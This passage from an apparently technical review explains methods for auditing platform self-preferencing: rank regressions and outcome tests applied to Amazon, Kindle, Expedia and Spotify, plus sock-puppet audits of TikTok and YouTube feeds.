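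To look for the cause of this large tilt, the reporters trained a program to predict which product would come first. Brand status alone predicted the top product correctly 70 per cent of the time, and was a more important predictor than star ratings, review counts or any of four other factors. The reporters left out price because pack sizes varied too much for a fair comparison. This is a serious gap, since Amazon's brands tend to be cheap.

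It is also uncertain whether the first result was part of the ranking. Of the Amazon products in first place, 83.9 per cent were labelled "featured from our brands". Amazon called these "merchandising placements" rather than search results, although they appeared in the same grid. If a separate rule filled that slot, Amazon's answer to Congress could have been accurate about its algorithm while shoppers still saw Amazon's products first. An auditor would then not find ψ in the score, because the preference would be in the separate rule.

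### A rank regression on real searches

For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) recruited frequent Amazon shoppers in the United States to install a browser extension that recorded what they saw. The data cover 184 people, 3,019 searches and 228,281 results. In searches that returned at least one Amazon brand, Amazon's brands ranked higher on average than other products (33, against 43). They were also cheaper ($26 on average, against $38) and had more than twice as many customer ratings, so some of the difference in rank may have been justified.

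The regression controlled for price, ratings, delivery, stock and how closely the product's title matched the search words. It also included a marker for sponsored results, which gives a useful yardstick because sellers pay for that visibility.

| Regression | Amazon brand | Sponsored | Amazon effect as a share of sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|
| No item features | −6.16 places | −7.09 places | 87% |
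| With item features | −3.84 | −6.55 | 59% |
| Without special strips such as "Highly Rated" | −3.17 | −5.97 | 53% |
| Only searches with an Amazon brand | −2.90 | −8.32 | 35% |
| Chance of a place in the top ten | +2.8 points | +9.8 points | 29% |

The last four rows are the basis for the paper's main finding, that Amazon's brands get 30 to 60 per cent of the prominence of sponsored products. This prominence doesn't seem to arise because shoppers like familiar names. When Farronato and colleagues added a marker for 86 major brands, such as Duracell and Heinz, those brands gained less than one place, which could be due to chance.

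The item features account for 38 per cent of the original gap of 6.16 places. To explain the rest, the missing features would have to account for about 1.7 times as much as all the recorded ones together. This is plausible because the recorded features explain little of the variation in rank. Adding them raised the share explained by the regression from 48.9 to only 51.6 per cent, so most of what determines the order within a search was unobserved. Farronato and colleagues concede that click and purchase rates, which they did not have, might justify the higher ranks. *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025) estimates that some shoppers value Amazon's brands more than similar products. The regression could also understate a boost to those brands, because it controls for the number of ratings, which earlier high ranks may have increased.

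### A study that found almost nothing

Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2024), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, came close to the opposite conclusion with data from Germany, France and the United Kingdom. They measured each product's visibility, a form of exposure. For each of about a million search terms, a data company multiplied the number of searches by the chance of a click at the product's rank. It then summed the results and divided by the total for all products on the site. The measure excluded sponsored results.

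Several sellers often offer the same product on Amazon. Amazon makes one of them the default seller, who holds the "buy box" on the product's page, and the choice changes over time. In their first study, Jürgensmeier and Skiera used these changes to compare the visibility of 2,276 products on days when Amazon itself held the buy box with days when another seller did. Because each product is compared with itself, its lasting qualities cancel out, including any they didn't record.

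Amazon had a significant advantage in only one of eight samples, the French best-sellers, where it was 4.9 per cent. Even if Amazon had no advantage anywhere, eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time. With the best-sellers of all three countries combined, the advantage was 1.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about −4 to +8 per cent, so a boost of a few per cent is still possible. More importantly, this design tests for a preference for Amazon as a seller, so it would miss a preference for Amazon's own brands, which nobody else sells.

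The second study compared each of 749 Amazon Basics products with up to five private-label rivals from the same narrow category, such as men's ski gloves. With controls included, Amazon Basics products were 46.0 per cent less visible than their rivals in France, 48.2 per cent less in the United Kingdom and 49.5 per cent less in Germany.

Before controls, the difference was only 9.6 per cent. Amazon Basics products sold better than their rivals and had 4.5 times as many reviews. The regression controls for both, so it predicted much more visibility than the products had. They also had 2.9 times as much visibility in sponsored results. This closely matches the algebra above, in which advertising raises sales and controlling for sales makes a boost look like a penalty.

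Jürgensmeier and Skiera matched their controls to the ranking factors that Amazon discloses under European rules, including how often customers bought an item, and checked them against a survey of 300 British shoppers. If Amazon's formula uses sales this way, the control is correct and the penalty may be real. They suggest that Amazon might hold back its most recognisable brand to avoid suspicion, or make up for low unpaid visibility with advertising, but they don't test the first idea and call the second a conjecture. They also argue that a missing feature could hide a preference only if Amazon's products were worse on it, which they think unlikely. That argument does not apply to sales and reviews, where the problem is including them. An outcome test on the same data found no preference either.

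### Why the two studies disagree

The two teams asked somewhat different questions:

| | Farronato and colleagues | Jürgensmeier and Skiera, Amazon Basics |
|---|---|---|
| Place and time | United States, 2022 | Germany, France, United Kingdom, 2020–21 |
| Searches | 3,019, nearly all different | About a million terms, daily |
| Personalised results | Yes | No |
| Sponsored results | Included, with a marker | Left out |
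| Prominence | Rank within a list | Share of expected clicks on the whole site |
| Compared with | Everything else in the same search | Up to five private-label rivals |
| Controls for sales | No | Yes |

The same search results could show an advantage for Amazon if a regression measures prominence by rank, but a penalty if it uses visibility. Suppose 70 per cent of users look at rank 2 and 33 per cent look at rank 5. Amazon's batteries come second in ten searches, and a rival's come fifth in forty, including the same ten. All the searches are equally popular. Amazon's product is three places higher in every search where both appear, but its visibility is 10 × 0.70 = 7, which is 47 per cent lower than the rival's 40 × 0.33 = 13.2.

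Personalisation could widen the difference. If Amazon shows its brands higher to people who have bought them before, that advantage would appear in the results from the panel of regular customers but not in anonymous searches. Amazon may also have used different rules in different countries or changed them between 2020 and 2022. Neither team applied the other's measure to its own data, so we don't know how much each difference contributes. The sales and review controls are probably the main reason the Amazon Basics penalty is so large, because most of it appeared only after they were added.

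### Advertising slots and grids

An audit that excludes sponsored results may miss the preference. In *Auditing the Grid-Based Placement of Private Label Products*, Jaiswal, Vunnam and colleagues (2024) ran 101 popular searches over ten days on Amazon.in and Flipkart, India's two largest online shops. Amazon's private labels filled 11.7 per cent of its advertising slots, and 15.16 per cent of those on the first page. Amazon had told investigators the figure was 2 to 3 per cent.

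These slots are fixed in the first, middle and last rows on Amazon.in, and in the first two positions and the whole last column on Flipkart. Their placement matters because shops show products in a grid, where earlier research found that attention peaks in the middle of a row instead of falling steadily. Farronato and colleagues numbered products from left to right and top to bottom, so their ranks may not follow attention very closely. Jaiswal and colleagues also had 68 people shop on a mock site, where private labels got three times as many clicks in the places Amazon puts them as in a random arrangement.

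The slot counts show only a tilt toward Amazon's brands, because they don't control for merit. Amazon's brands may have bid more than others for the slots. But Amazon also runs the auction, so its bid is a payment from one part of the company to another. An auditor would need Amazon's internal accounts to know whether it paid the market price.

### A sudden change in October 2023

An auditor can get round missing features by watching the coefficient over time. Let u be the number of places that Amazon's brands gain from appeal the auditor can't record. A single snapshot gives only the sum of u and the boost's effect. With two snapshots,

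change in α = (boost effect after + u) − (boost effect before + u) = change in boost effect

provided that u stays the same. Shoppers' opinion of a brand of batteries rarely changes within a few weeks, so a sudden jump in α probably comes from the ranking system.

*Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (Waldfogel, 2024) found such a jump. Waldfogel ran 100 common searches every week on 22 of Amazon's national sites from June 2023 to March 2024 and collected over 8 million listings. On 6 September 2023, the European Commission named Amazon a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, which bars gatekeepers from ranking their own products more favourably than similar ones from other companies. Amazon had until March 2024 to comply.

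Before the designation, Amazon's brands ranked 31.9 places higher than other products with similar prices, ratings and delivery. Afterwards the advantage was 10.6 places smaller, and the weekly estimates show that the drop was abrupt. Waldfogel's revised version, *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny* (2024), dates the drop to October 2023, soon after both the designation and a US Federal Trade Commission lawsuit accusing Amazon of biasing its search results towards its own products.

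A general change to the ranking formula would probably have moved other brands too. Waldfogel estimated the same coefficient for Anker, Logitech, Samsung and five other common brands, and it stayed roughly flat. Amazon had also been closing some of its house brands, which could have changed the mix of products. In the revised version, Waldfogel therefore looks separately at products Amazon was still selling, and finds that the chance of an Amazon product appearing in the first 150 or so results fell by about 8 percentage points. A product counts as still on sale only if it appeared in the same search within the previous 30 days and again within the next 30, so a product that Amazon kept in stock but never showed again would drop out of the calculation.

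Only about a quarter of the ten-place change came from the same products moving down. The rest came from changes in which products appeared. For example, if Amazon has products at ranks 5, 10 and 60, their average rank is 25. If the product at rank 5 drops off the list, the average becomes 35, ten places worse, although neither of the others has moved down. In Waldfogel's data, the number of Amazon products in roughly the top 30 places fell by about half, while the number further down hardly changed.

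A modest cut in a boost would drop a product from rank 5 to rank 20 or 40, usually still within the first 150. When products vanish from good positions, it looks more like they have lost a special slot, such as the "featured from our brands" placements that The Markup had found two years earlier. Waldfogel does not test this explanation.

The break is much better evidence that Amazon changed how it treated its own brands than a snapshot would be, but it cannot show which treatment was fair. In March 2024 Amazon said that its ranking was unbiased and did not distinguish between its own products and other companies' products. Waldfogel points out that if this was true in March, then the better ranks Amazon's brands had the previous summer reflected a preference for them. But the change would be the same size if the brands had deserved their earlier ranks and Amazon had begun to penalise them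 under pressure from regulators.

The reason for the change is also uncertain. The change was almost the same in Europe as elsewhere, with a difference of 0.7 places and a standard error of 1.3. If the European law had caused it, one might expect a larger change in Europe. Amazon may have applied the European rule worldwide, responded to the American lawsuit, or made a commercial decision that happened to fall in the same month.

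### A single ranking that nobody can query

Waldfogel could repeat his searches every week, but an auditor sometimes has just one list, such as a ranking of job applicants, and cannot run the system again. Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026) designed a method called Condor for this case in *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*. They intended it for race and gender bias, but the same calculation works with a marker for a platform's own products.

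For every two items in the list, Condor computes how similar they are in features, group and rank. It then removes the part of the group and rank similarities that the feature similarities can predict. It makes these predictions with flexible curves, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the equation's shape. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how strongly the remaining group and rank similarities are associated. To judge whether a score is high, Condor redraws the group labels 1,000 times from a model that predicts them from the features alone. If 12 of the 1,000 random labellings score as high as the real one, the p-value is 0.012.

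Ferrara and colleagues combine this with a simpler test of whether group and rank are related before any controls:

| Related before controls? | Related after controls? | Their reading |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The group has no influence |
| Yes | No | The group affects rank only through the features |
| Yes | Yes | The group affects rank directly |
| No | Yes | Impossible |

The result in the table's last row can occur. If a shop's own products are worse than average and a boost lifts them back to an average rank, group and rank will look unrelated until the auditor controls for quality. The proof behind the table overlooks two influences that cancel out, so an auditor who gets this result should take it seriously.

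In simulations with 1,000 items, Condor reported no direct influence where the group had none and generally detected it where it existed. It also reported no influence when the group labels were random noise, whereas two older methods did report one. It was less sensitive with real data on American criminal defendants, whom the researchers ranked by a weighted mixture of a feature-based score and a group-based score. When the group-based score had less than half the weight, Condor reported no influence. Ferrara and colleagues count this as correct, although any weight above zero is a direct influence in their own setup. A report of no influence from Condor therefore doesn't rule out a moderate boost.

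The causal reading also depends on assumptions that suit job applicants better than products. It assumes that the ranking cannot affect the features. A new ranking of applicants can't change their exam results, but a shop's past rankings help determine today's reviews and sales. It also assumes that nothing causes group membership, which is reasonable for race or gender, but a platform chooses which products to sell under its own name. If the platform picks designs that customers already like for reasons the auditor cannot see, its products will rank well on merit, and Condor will report a direct influence where there is no boost.

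## Do sales and clicks after ranking reveal the preference better?

In a rank regression, anything that makes a product appeal to shoppers can look like a boost if the auditor has not recorded it. The outcome test instead uses what shoppers do after the platform has ranked the products. When a platform puts two products at the same rank, it in effect gives them about the same score. If one is the platform's own product and it sells less than the other, the platform probably ranked it too high.

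*On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) traces the idea to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1957 that biased people act as if they were willing to pay for their bias. Becker later gave the example of a bank whose loans to black borrowers earn more than its loans to white borrowers. Such a bank may be holding black applicants to a stricter standard and turning away profitable customers. Similarly, a shop that pushes its own products loses sales by doing so.

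### From a ranking rule to a regression

Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, derive the test from a model of the platform's aims. The platform ranks products by

score = κ₁ × ln(price) + κ₂ × δ + ψ × A + error

where ln is the natural logarithm and A is again the marker for favoured items. Merit, δ, already reflects the fact that shoppers dislike high prices, so κ₁ measures only the platform's own interest in price.

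Suppose ψ is zero. If κ₁ is also zero, the platform puts the products that shoppers like most at the top, which is the best order for shoppers. If κ₁ equals κ₂, it ranks by expected revenue, because sales at a given rank are roughly proportional to e^δ in the model, so revenue is roughly proportional to price × e^δ, whose logarithm is ln(price) + δ. Values of κ₁ between zero and κ₂ trade off the interests of shoppers and sellers. Reimers and Waldfogel count none of these rules as biased, because they define bias as a nonzero ψ, which makes shoppers or sellers worse off without a matching gain for the other side.

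A platform can have a positive ψ just because it pursues its own income. Suppose it keeps 15 per cent of the price when it sells another publisher's ebook and the whole price when it sells its own, and extra copies cost nothing. If it ranks by the money it keeps, it multiplies each title's expected revenue by the share it keeps. This gives its own titles a logarithmic advantage of ln(1/0.15), or about 1.9.

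Two products at the same rank have roughly the same score, S. Leaving out the error and solving for merit gives

δ = S/κ₂ − (κ₁/κ₂) × ln(price) − (ψ/κ₂) × A

The auditor cannot see δ. But in the model, the logarithm of sales is merit plus a position effect plus a constant, so a difference in log sales between two products at the same rank is a difference in merit. The auditor can therefore run this regression:

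ln(sales) = a constant for each rank − (κ₁/κ₂) × ln(price) − (ψ/κ₂) × A + error

The constants, which economists call rank dummies, absorb both the position effect and the score that each rank requires. (Reimers and Waldfogel print a plus sign before the last term, but they interpret their results as the minus sign requires.)

If κ₂ is 1 and the boost is 0.5, favoured products sell 61 per cent (e^−0.5) as much as other products with the same rank and price. A negative coefficient on the marker therefore points to a boost, and a positive one to a handicap. The auditor needs no ratings, reviews or delivery dates. Even a quality that no outsider has recorded, such as actual battery life, does not distort the result as long as the platform takes it into account and it affects sales.

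### A simulation with a known boost

Reimers and Waldfogel compared the two tests on simulated platforms, where they knew the true boost. Each run had 200 markets with 50 products each. Sales depended on two qualities, X and Z, each worth 50 units per standard deviation, plus noise with a standard deviation of 100. The platform could see both qualities, but the auditor could see only X. Each step down the list cut sales by about 2 per cent.

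About 16 per cent of the products belonged to the platform. The researchers used seven values, from −0.75 to 0.75, for the correlation between Z and the variable that decided ownership, and nine values of ψ, from −100 to 100. They ran the simulation 500 times for each of the 63 combinations. They counted a test as correct if it found the true direction of the bias, or found no bias when there was none.

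The rank regression was correct in 78 per cent of cases and the outcome test in 98 per cent (96 per cent when it used log sales). The outcome test erred only by missing small biases. The rank regression found a significant bias in the wrong direction in 28.6 per cent of cases when the true bias was a third of a standard deviation of sales, and in 14.3 per cent when it was two thirds.

When there was no bias, the rank regression was correct only 13 per cent of the time, largely because of the settings chosen. With 10,000 products in each run, almost any link between ownership and hidden quality shows up as bias in the regression. The result can therefore be right only when that correlation is zero, which was the case in one setting in seven. When Reimers and Waldfogel also controlled for Z, the regression was correct 93 per cent of the time when there was no bias and every time when there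 was.

Two of the simulated platforms showed the same tilt towards their own products, for different reasons. One had a boost of 75, about a standard deviation of sales, and its products had no advantage in hidden quality. The other had no boost, but a correlation of 0.75 between ownership and Z. On both, the platform's products had an average rank of 14, compared with the 25.5 that equally good products would get from an even-handed ranking. Sales distinguish the two cases. On the first platform, one of the platform's products at rank 14 sells about 57 fewer units than another product at that rank, which is the boost of 75 reduced by the position effect. On the second, the platform's products and others at the same rank sell equally well on average.

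However, the comparison favored the outcome test. The simulation met the conditions that test needs: the platform gave each quality its correct weight, its forecasting errors were unrelated to ownership, position affected both groups equally, all markets drew their products from the same pool, and the auditor had exact sales figures. The rank regression, meanwhile, lacked Z, which accounted for half of the predictable variation in sales. The simulation is good evidence that unrecorded qualities can ruin a rank regression, but it doesn't show how the outcome test performs when its own assumptions fail.

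### Ebooks, hotels and songs

Reimers and Waldfogel also ran both tests on real data from three platforms:

| | Amazon's ebooks on Kindle Daily Deals | Chain hotels on Expedia | Major-label songs on Spotify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank regression | Ranks 24% better than features justify | 0.6 places too low | 1.2 places too high |
| Result at the same rank | 50% fewer sales | 0.8 points more likely to be booked | About 47% more streams |
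| Outcome test | Far too high | 1.8 places too low | 4.2 places too low |

On its Kindle Daily Deals page, Amazon promotes about 50 ebooks each day, some from its own publishing arm. Over 76 days in 2022, Amazon's titles ranked 17.5 on average, against 26.5 for the others. Amazon's titles were cheaper ($2.26 on average, against $4.17) but sold less than half as many copies. Both tests indicate a boost, but their estimates of its size differ greatly.

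The size of the boost is much less certain than its direction. To express the boost in terms of rank, Reimers and Waldfogel had to estimate how fast merit falls down the page, which they did by subtracting the position effect from the fall in sales. They estimated the position effect from titles that appeared at different ranks on different days. By their estimate, Amazon's titles deserved ranks 43 times worse than they got, so a title in second place belonged at the bottom. But if the true position effect were one standard error smaller than estimated, the factor would be 11, and if it were one standard error larger, nearly 5,000. The direction doesn't depend on this estimate, because the position effect cancels out when items at the same rank are compared.

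Their full model also estimates the weights in the platform's score. For Kindle deals, the weight on merit was about five times the weight on log price, and for Expedia one and a half times. Both platforms seemed to give more weight to shoppers' benefit than a platform seeking only revenue would. Without the boost, Amazon's titles would have had an average rank of 41.1. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that the boost reduced shoppers' benefit by 3.3 per cent and revenue by 5.3 per cent, though they describe these figures as illustrations of the method.

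The cost estimates assume that sellers would keep their prices the same if the ranking changed. Reimers and Waldfogel support this assumption with Waldfogel's finding that the relative prices of Amazon's brands did not change when their ranks fell in 2023. *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (2026) assumes instead that a new ranking rule changes sellers' incentives to cut prices and advertise. If so, removing a boost could help or harm shoppers in ways that a calculation with fixed prices would miss.

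Expedia owns no hotels, so Reimers and Waldfogel tested whether it treated chains differently from independent hotels. The gap of 0.8 percentage points was fairly large relative to the average listing's chance of a booking in these searches, which was about 4 per cent, but correcting it would have moved chains up by only a place or two. Expedia might have ranked chains too low without any policy on them, by underestimating how much travellers liked them.

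### Opposite answers about Spotify

The two tests give contradictory results for New Music Friday, a weekly playlist of 50 new songs that Spotify makes for each country. Human editors choose the order, but the test works the same way as it does for software. The major record labels owned about 18 per cent of Spotify in 2008 and 6 per cent in 2018, and independent labels worried that Spotify would favour the majors' songs.

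Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel (2021), in *Playlisting Favorites*, examined 14,747 top-20 places on these playlists in 26 countries in 2017. A rank regression, with controls for the artist's past streams and for musical features such as tempo and key, estimated that independent songs were ranked about 1.1 places too low, which seemed to confirm the labels' fears. The outcome test gave the opposite result. Independent songs drew fewer streams than major-label songs at the same rank, equivalent to a boost of about 2 places. Songs by women also drew fewer streams than songs by men at the same rank, equivalent to a boost of 1.4 places, though this gap appeared only outside the top ten.

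Both results can accurately describe the data. Major-label songs may have had some appeal that the controls missed. Editors who noticed it would rank these songs higher than tempo and past streams would predict. If the editors accounted for only part of that appeal, the songs would still do better than their ranks implied.

Aguiar and colleagues also calculated how much the editors seemed to value each kind of stream. Suppose an independent song at rank 2 gets 100,000 streams and a major-label song at rank 3 gets 130,000. Editors who keep that order are acting as if an independent stream were worth at least 1.3 major-label streams. If the major-label song at rank 1 gets 150,000, the value can be at most 1.5, or they would have put the independent song first. Using averages for all the lists, the researchers estimated that editors valued an independent stream at 1.40 to 1.45 major-label streams,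 and a stream of a song by a woman at 1.08 to 1.17 streams of a song by a man.

Reimers and Waldfogel used almost the same data but arrived at 4.2 places instead of 2. Both studies divided the gap in streams by the fall in streams from one rank to the next. The earlier study used the whole fall, but Reimers and Waldfogel first removed the part caused by position, a little over half. Putting that part back lowers their figure to 1.9. Their 4.2 is the better measure of how many places a song would move if editors ranked on merit alone.

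Heavier advertising by major labels after release could also explain the gap. Aguiar and colleagues found nearly the same result using only first-week streams, and the gap remained when they controlled for the followers of other playlists that carried each song. Radio play and advertising outside Spotify could still have contributed. The data are also limited for less popular songs, because Spotify published streams only for each country's daily top 200, which about a third of the entries reached.

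*Platform Power Struggle* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen, 2024) extended the analysis to more playlists and to 2017 through 2020. Compared with playlists run by the major labels, Spotify's own playlists promoted independent songs more than the songs' later success justified, but so did playlists run by other people. The major labels' playlists may therefore have been the unusual ones, since those labels had their own songs to promote. Spotify did have a motive to favor independent songs, because people in the industry generally believe that it pays less for independent music. The 2021 study had suggested another possible motive, that Spotify was responding to criticism. We can't tell from the streams alone which motive Spotify acted on, or whether its editors simply overestimated independent songs.

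### Comparing like with like

The outcome test assumes that position has the same effect on favoured items as on others. Suppose a shop boosts its own products by 0.5 in its ranking and also gives them an eye-catching badge that raises their sales by 65 per cent. The extra sales cancel out the shortfall in sales that would have revealed the boost. A dull label that shoppers take for an advertisement would lower sales and make an unbiased ranking look biased.

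The lists must also be comparable. A product needs more merit to come third among excellent headphones than among poor ones. If a platform's products appear mostly in weak lists, they will sell less than other products at the same ranks, even if the platform doesn't boost them.

*An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021) avoids this problem by comparing neighbours within a list. If a platform ranks by expected sales, its own products should sell at least as well on average as the rival products ranked directly below them, after correcting for position. For example, if a product sells 1.3 times as much at rank 2 as it would at rank 3, the auditor multiplies the sales of the product at rank 3 by 1.3. If the rival products still sell better on average, the platform could have raised sales by swapping each pair.

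Roth and colleagues proved that when the auditor knows only ranks, groups and outcomes, these comparisons are the only possible evidence that a ranking is biased. If the higher product does at least as well in every comparison, an unbiased platform with suitable private information could have produced the same data. This test can therefore miss a small boost too, though it is less likely to do so in long lists, where neighbouring products are closer in merit.

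*The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes a related difficulty in lending, hiring and policing. A bank may lend to everyone with at least an 80 per cent chance of repaying. If most approved applicants in one group have a 95 per cent chance and most in another have an 82 per cent chance, the first group will repay more often, although the bank applied the same standard to both. Comparing items at the same rank reduces this problem but does not remove it, especially at rank 1, where there is no upper limit on how good an item can be. A superb product that would have come first without help will outsell the usual winner, and its sales could hide a boost that put several mediocre products first in other lists.

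Poor sales data can make a fair ranking look biased or hide a real bias. The Kindle sales figures came from a company that infers them from Amazon's public sales ranks. Nearly all of Amazon's own titles, but only some of the others, were also available through Kindle Unlimited, a subscription service. The figures may not separate borrowing from buying correctly, and if they missed half the sales of Amazon's titles, that error would explain the whole gap. The Expedia data include too many successful searches, since 91.6 per cent of searches with the normal ranking ended in a booking, compared with 12.5 per cent of those in random order. An auditor who scrapes result pages usually has no sales data at all.

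### Poor forecasts and other aims

The outcome test also assumes that the platform predicts merit equally well for both groups. Roth and colleagues were able to compare the test's results with the true scores. LinkedIn's InstaJobs program scored members on how likely they were to apply for a job and get a recruiter's attention, then used the scores to decide whom to notify. The researchers used these scores to rank the top 11 candidates for each of about 193,000 jobs. At all ten pairs of neighbouring ranks, men directly below women had better outcomes on average than those women, and the difference was statistically significant at eight of them. Men directly above women also did better, as one would expect from their higher rank.

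The test therefore indicated that the program ranked women too high, and the scores confirmed it, because men did better than women with the same score. But the cause was an error in the forecasts, which underestimated men relative to women. Skewed training data could have produced that error without anyone at LinkedIn wanting to favour women. An auditor without the scores would have seen the same pattern if LinkedIn had deliberately added a bonus for women.

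Canay and colleagues analyse this ambiguity using the example of a judge who releases defendants before trial if their expected misconduct is below some threshold. Three things can make the threshold differ between black and white defendants: the judge's prejudice, errors in predicting misconduct, and other considerations, such as whether defendants would lose their job if detained. Even with perfect data on the borderline cases, the outcome test can measure only the sum of the three. Similarly, a value of ψ from an outcome test combines any deliberate boost with forecasting errors and with other aims that affect the two groups differently.

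They also proved that the test can give the wrong direction when the decision-maker has aims that the researcher does not observe, even if those aims have nothing to do with the group. Suppose a shop adds a point to the score of every lightweight product because it is cheap to ship. The rule is the same for everyone, and half the products in each group are light. The rivals' products happen to be better:

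| Product | Merit | Bonus for low weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's own, light | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Shop's own, heavy | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Rival's, light | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Rival's, heavy | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The shop's light product and the rival's heavy one both score 9, so they get similar ranks, but the rival's product sells better. An auditor who doesn't know about the bonus for light products will conclude that the shop boosts its own products by a point. If the shop's products were the better ones, the same rule would look like a handicap. Here the auditor could avoid the mistake by comparing only products of equal weight, but that requires knowing that weight matters, and the outcome test was supposed to work without such knowledge.

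Canay and colleagues showed that the test is valid if the threshold varies only with the group and things the researcher can observe. A platform that ranks purely by expected purchases would meet this condition. Many platforms also consider variety, delivery costs or advertising income, so an auditor would have to argue case by case that they meet it.

Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, defends a more modest use of the test, which is to reject the claim that a decision-maker ranks people by an accurate prediction of some prescribed outcome, whatever information went into the prediction. According to a Becker Friedman Institute summary, a decision-maker could fail the test because of biased beliefs or systematic mistakes instead of a taste for discrimination.

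This version suits a platform that has publicly stated its aim. If a shop tells regulators that it ranks by likelihood of purchase, but its own products consistently sell less than others at the same rank, either its statement is incomplete or it overestimates how likely its own products are to sell. Rival sellers lose out either way. If the shop says it also considers shipping costs, the auditor has to include those costs in the outcome, and outsiders rarely have the figures.

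### Ownership may count only through value to the user

The Digital Markets Act requires equal treatment only for "similar" products. In *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, Haupt (2026) judges similarity by how users would respond to the products. Under this test, ownership may affect an offer's rank only by changing the offer's predicted value to the user, which Haupt measures by clicks or purchases.

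The core of the definition has two parts. First, the platform must forecast how users would respond to each offer at each possible rank, and the forecasts must be calibrated. If the platform predicts that 5 per cent of users would buy offers of a certain kind at rank 3, then 5 per cent must buy when it puts such offers there, whether or not it owns them. This stops a platform from justifying high ranks with forecasts that overstate how well users would respond to its own products. Second, once we know an offer's forecasts and the competing offers, knowing whether the platform owns the offer must not help us predict its rank.

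Haupt rejects the simpler rule of banning the ranking software from using ownership at all, because shoppers may really prefer the platform's products to others with the same listed features. A system that ignored ownership would then rank the platform's products too low. A platform could also evade the ban by using a feature that indirectly reveals ownership, such as who ships the product.

Haupt's definition is stricter than Reimers and Waldfogel's in one respect. Suppose two products would attract equal numbers of buyers at every rank, but the platform's own product costs more. A platform that ranks by revenue will put its own product first. Reimers and Waldfogel would not call this biased, because the same rule applies to all sellers. Under Haupt's definition, it is self-preferencing if the platform's products are generally more expensive, because ownership then predicts rank even among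 products with equal forecasts.

To show that it complies, a platform would first screen the features in its ranking rule. It could use those that correlate strongly with ownership to help predict users' responses, but not to set the rank directly. It would then randomise the order for a small share of visitors, perhaps 0.01 per cent, and use their responses to calibrate its forecasts. Finally, it would test whether its declared ranking rule reproduces the rankings that users saw. This requires internal records and the power to change the order, so an outsider could not do it without the platform's help.

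By the logic of the outcome test, if a platform's offers attract more clicks than rivals' offers with the same forecasts, the platform has underrated its own offers, which suggests the opposite of self-preferencing. One of Haupt's examples needs correcting on this point. In it, 12 per cent of users click on the platform's offers in a prominent slot, and 10 per cent click on comparable offers from rivals. The platform then assigns the slot at random among offers with equal forecasts, and Haupt takes a remaining lead for the platform's offers as a sign of self-preferencing. The experiment tests the forecasts, so to find out whether ownership affects who gets the slot, a regulator would also need to look at how the platform assigns it outside the experiment.

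The burden of proof in Haupt's procedure also favours the platform. The procedure assumes there is no self-preferencing, and the platform passes unless the tests reject that assumption. The tests are less likely to find a violation when the platform randomises less traffic, so a regulator would have to set a minimum amount of randomised traffic in advance.

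## What can test accounts and scraping show about a personalised feed?

An auditor can collect data for a rank regression on a shopping site by typing in a search and copying the results. A social media feed is harder to copy because the platform makes a separate list for each user, based on the accounts they follow, the posts they have reacted to and perhaps their age or location. The list also changes at every visit. To see such a feed, an auditor needs an account that the platform treats as an ordinary user's, and usually needs many.

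### How a sock-puppet audit works

A recent audit of TikTok is a good example of the design. The Digital Services Act forbids platforms from targeting advertising at minors by profiling them, and researchers tested whether TikTok complied. *D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026), a report from the Slovak research institute KInIT, describes the audit.

The researchers created matched TikTok accounts, some posing as minors and some as adults. They gave each account an interest (beauty, fitness, gaming or politics), which it signalled through the videos it watched. The minor and adult accounts had the same interests, so they differed only in age. The researchers recorded the videos TikTok recommended and sorted them into formal advertisements, disclosed promotions, undisclosed promotions and everything else. They then compared how closely each kind of video matched the account's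 interest.

TikTok seemed to obey the rule for formal advertisements, which it did not tailor to minors' interests. But promotions by influencers, whether disclosed or not, matched minors' interests more closely than formal advertisements matched adults' interests.

Real teenagers and adults differ in what they watch as well as in age, so a difference between their feeds could come from either. In a sock-puppet audit, the auditor sets each account's behaviour and declared age, and can change one without changing the other.

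However, the comparison can show only differences in how a system treats users. Suppose a platform added the same boost to its owner's posts in every feed. Minors and adults would both see more of those posts, so comparing their feeds would not reveal the boost. To detect it, the auditor would need to compare against a feed without the boost.

### Telling a difference from noise

Two accounts with identical settings will still see different posts. New material arrives all the time, servers in different places may hold different versions of the catalogue, and the platform may be testing a new feature on some of its users.

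Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) tried to control for all of these in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems*. The accounts they compared reached each point in the recommendations within a few seconds of each other, so a newly uploaded video was unlikely to reach only one of them. All the accounts connected from one location to servers in one region. The researchers ran at least eight synchronised crawls for each setting they tested, to reduce the influence of YouTube's own experiments.

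Accounts with identical settings, or twins, also show how much difference to expect from noise alone:

effect of a setting = difference between accounts with different settings − difference between twins

Suppose 48 per cent of the posts shown to a young account never reach an older one, and 40 per cent of the posts shown to one of two identical accounts never reach the other. Age can then explain only 8 percentage points of the difference between the young and older accounts, so the 48 per cent figure alone would overstate personalisation by age.

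Comparing twin accounts on YouTube requires many accounts because watching a video changes the recommendations that follow. Each video led to at least 40 recommendations, and an account that followed one could not go back and try another with a clean history. Chandio and colleagues therefore used a separate account for every path and followed only five paths from each starting video.

### Scraping without an account

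A scraper that doesn't log in collects the list that a platform shows to logged-out visitors. This is enough to detect a boost that applies to everyone, and The Markup searched Amazon this way. But the method misses personalised results and doesn't show how many people see each list. It also doesn't work for a feed like X's, which depends on whom the user follows, because logged-out visitors have no equivalent list.

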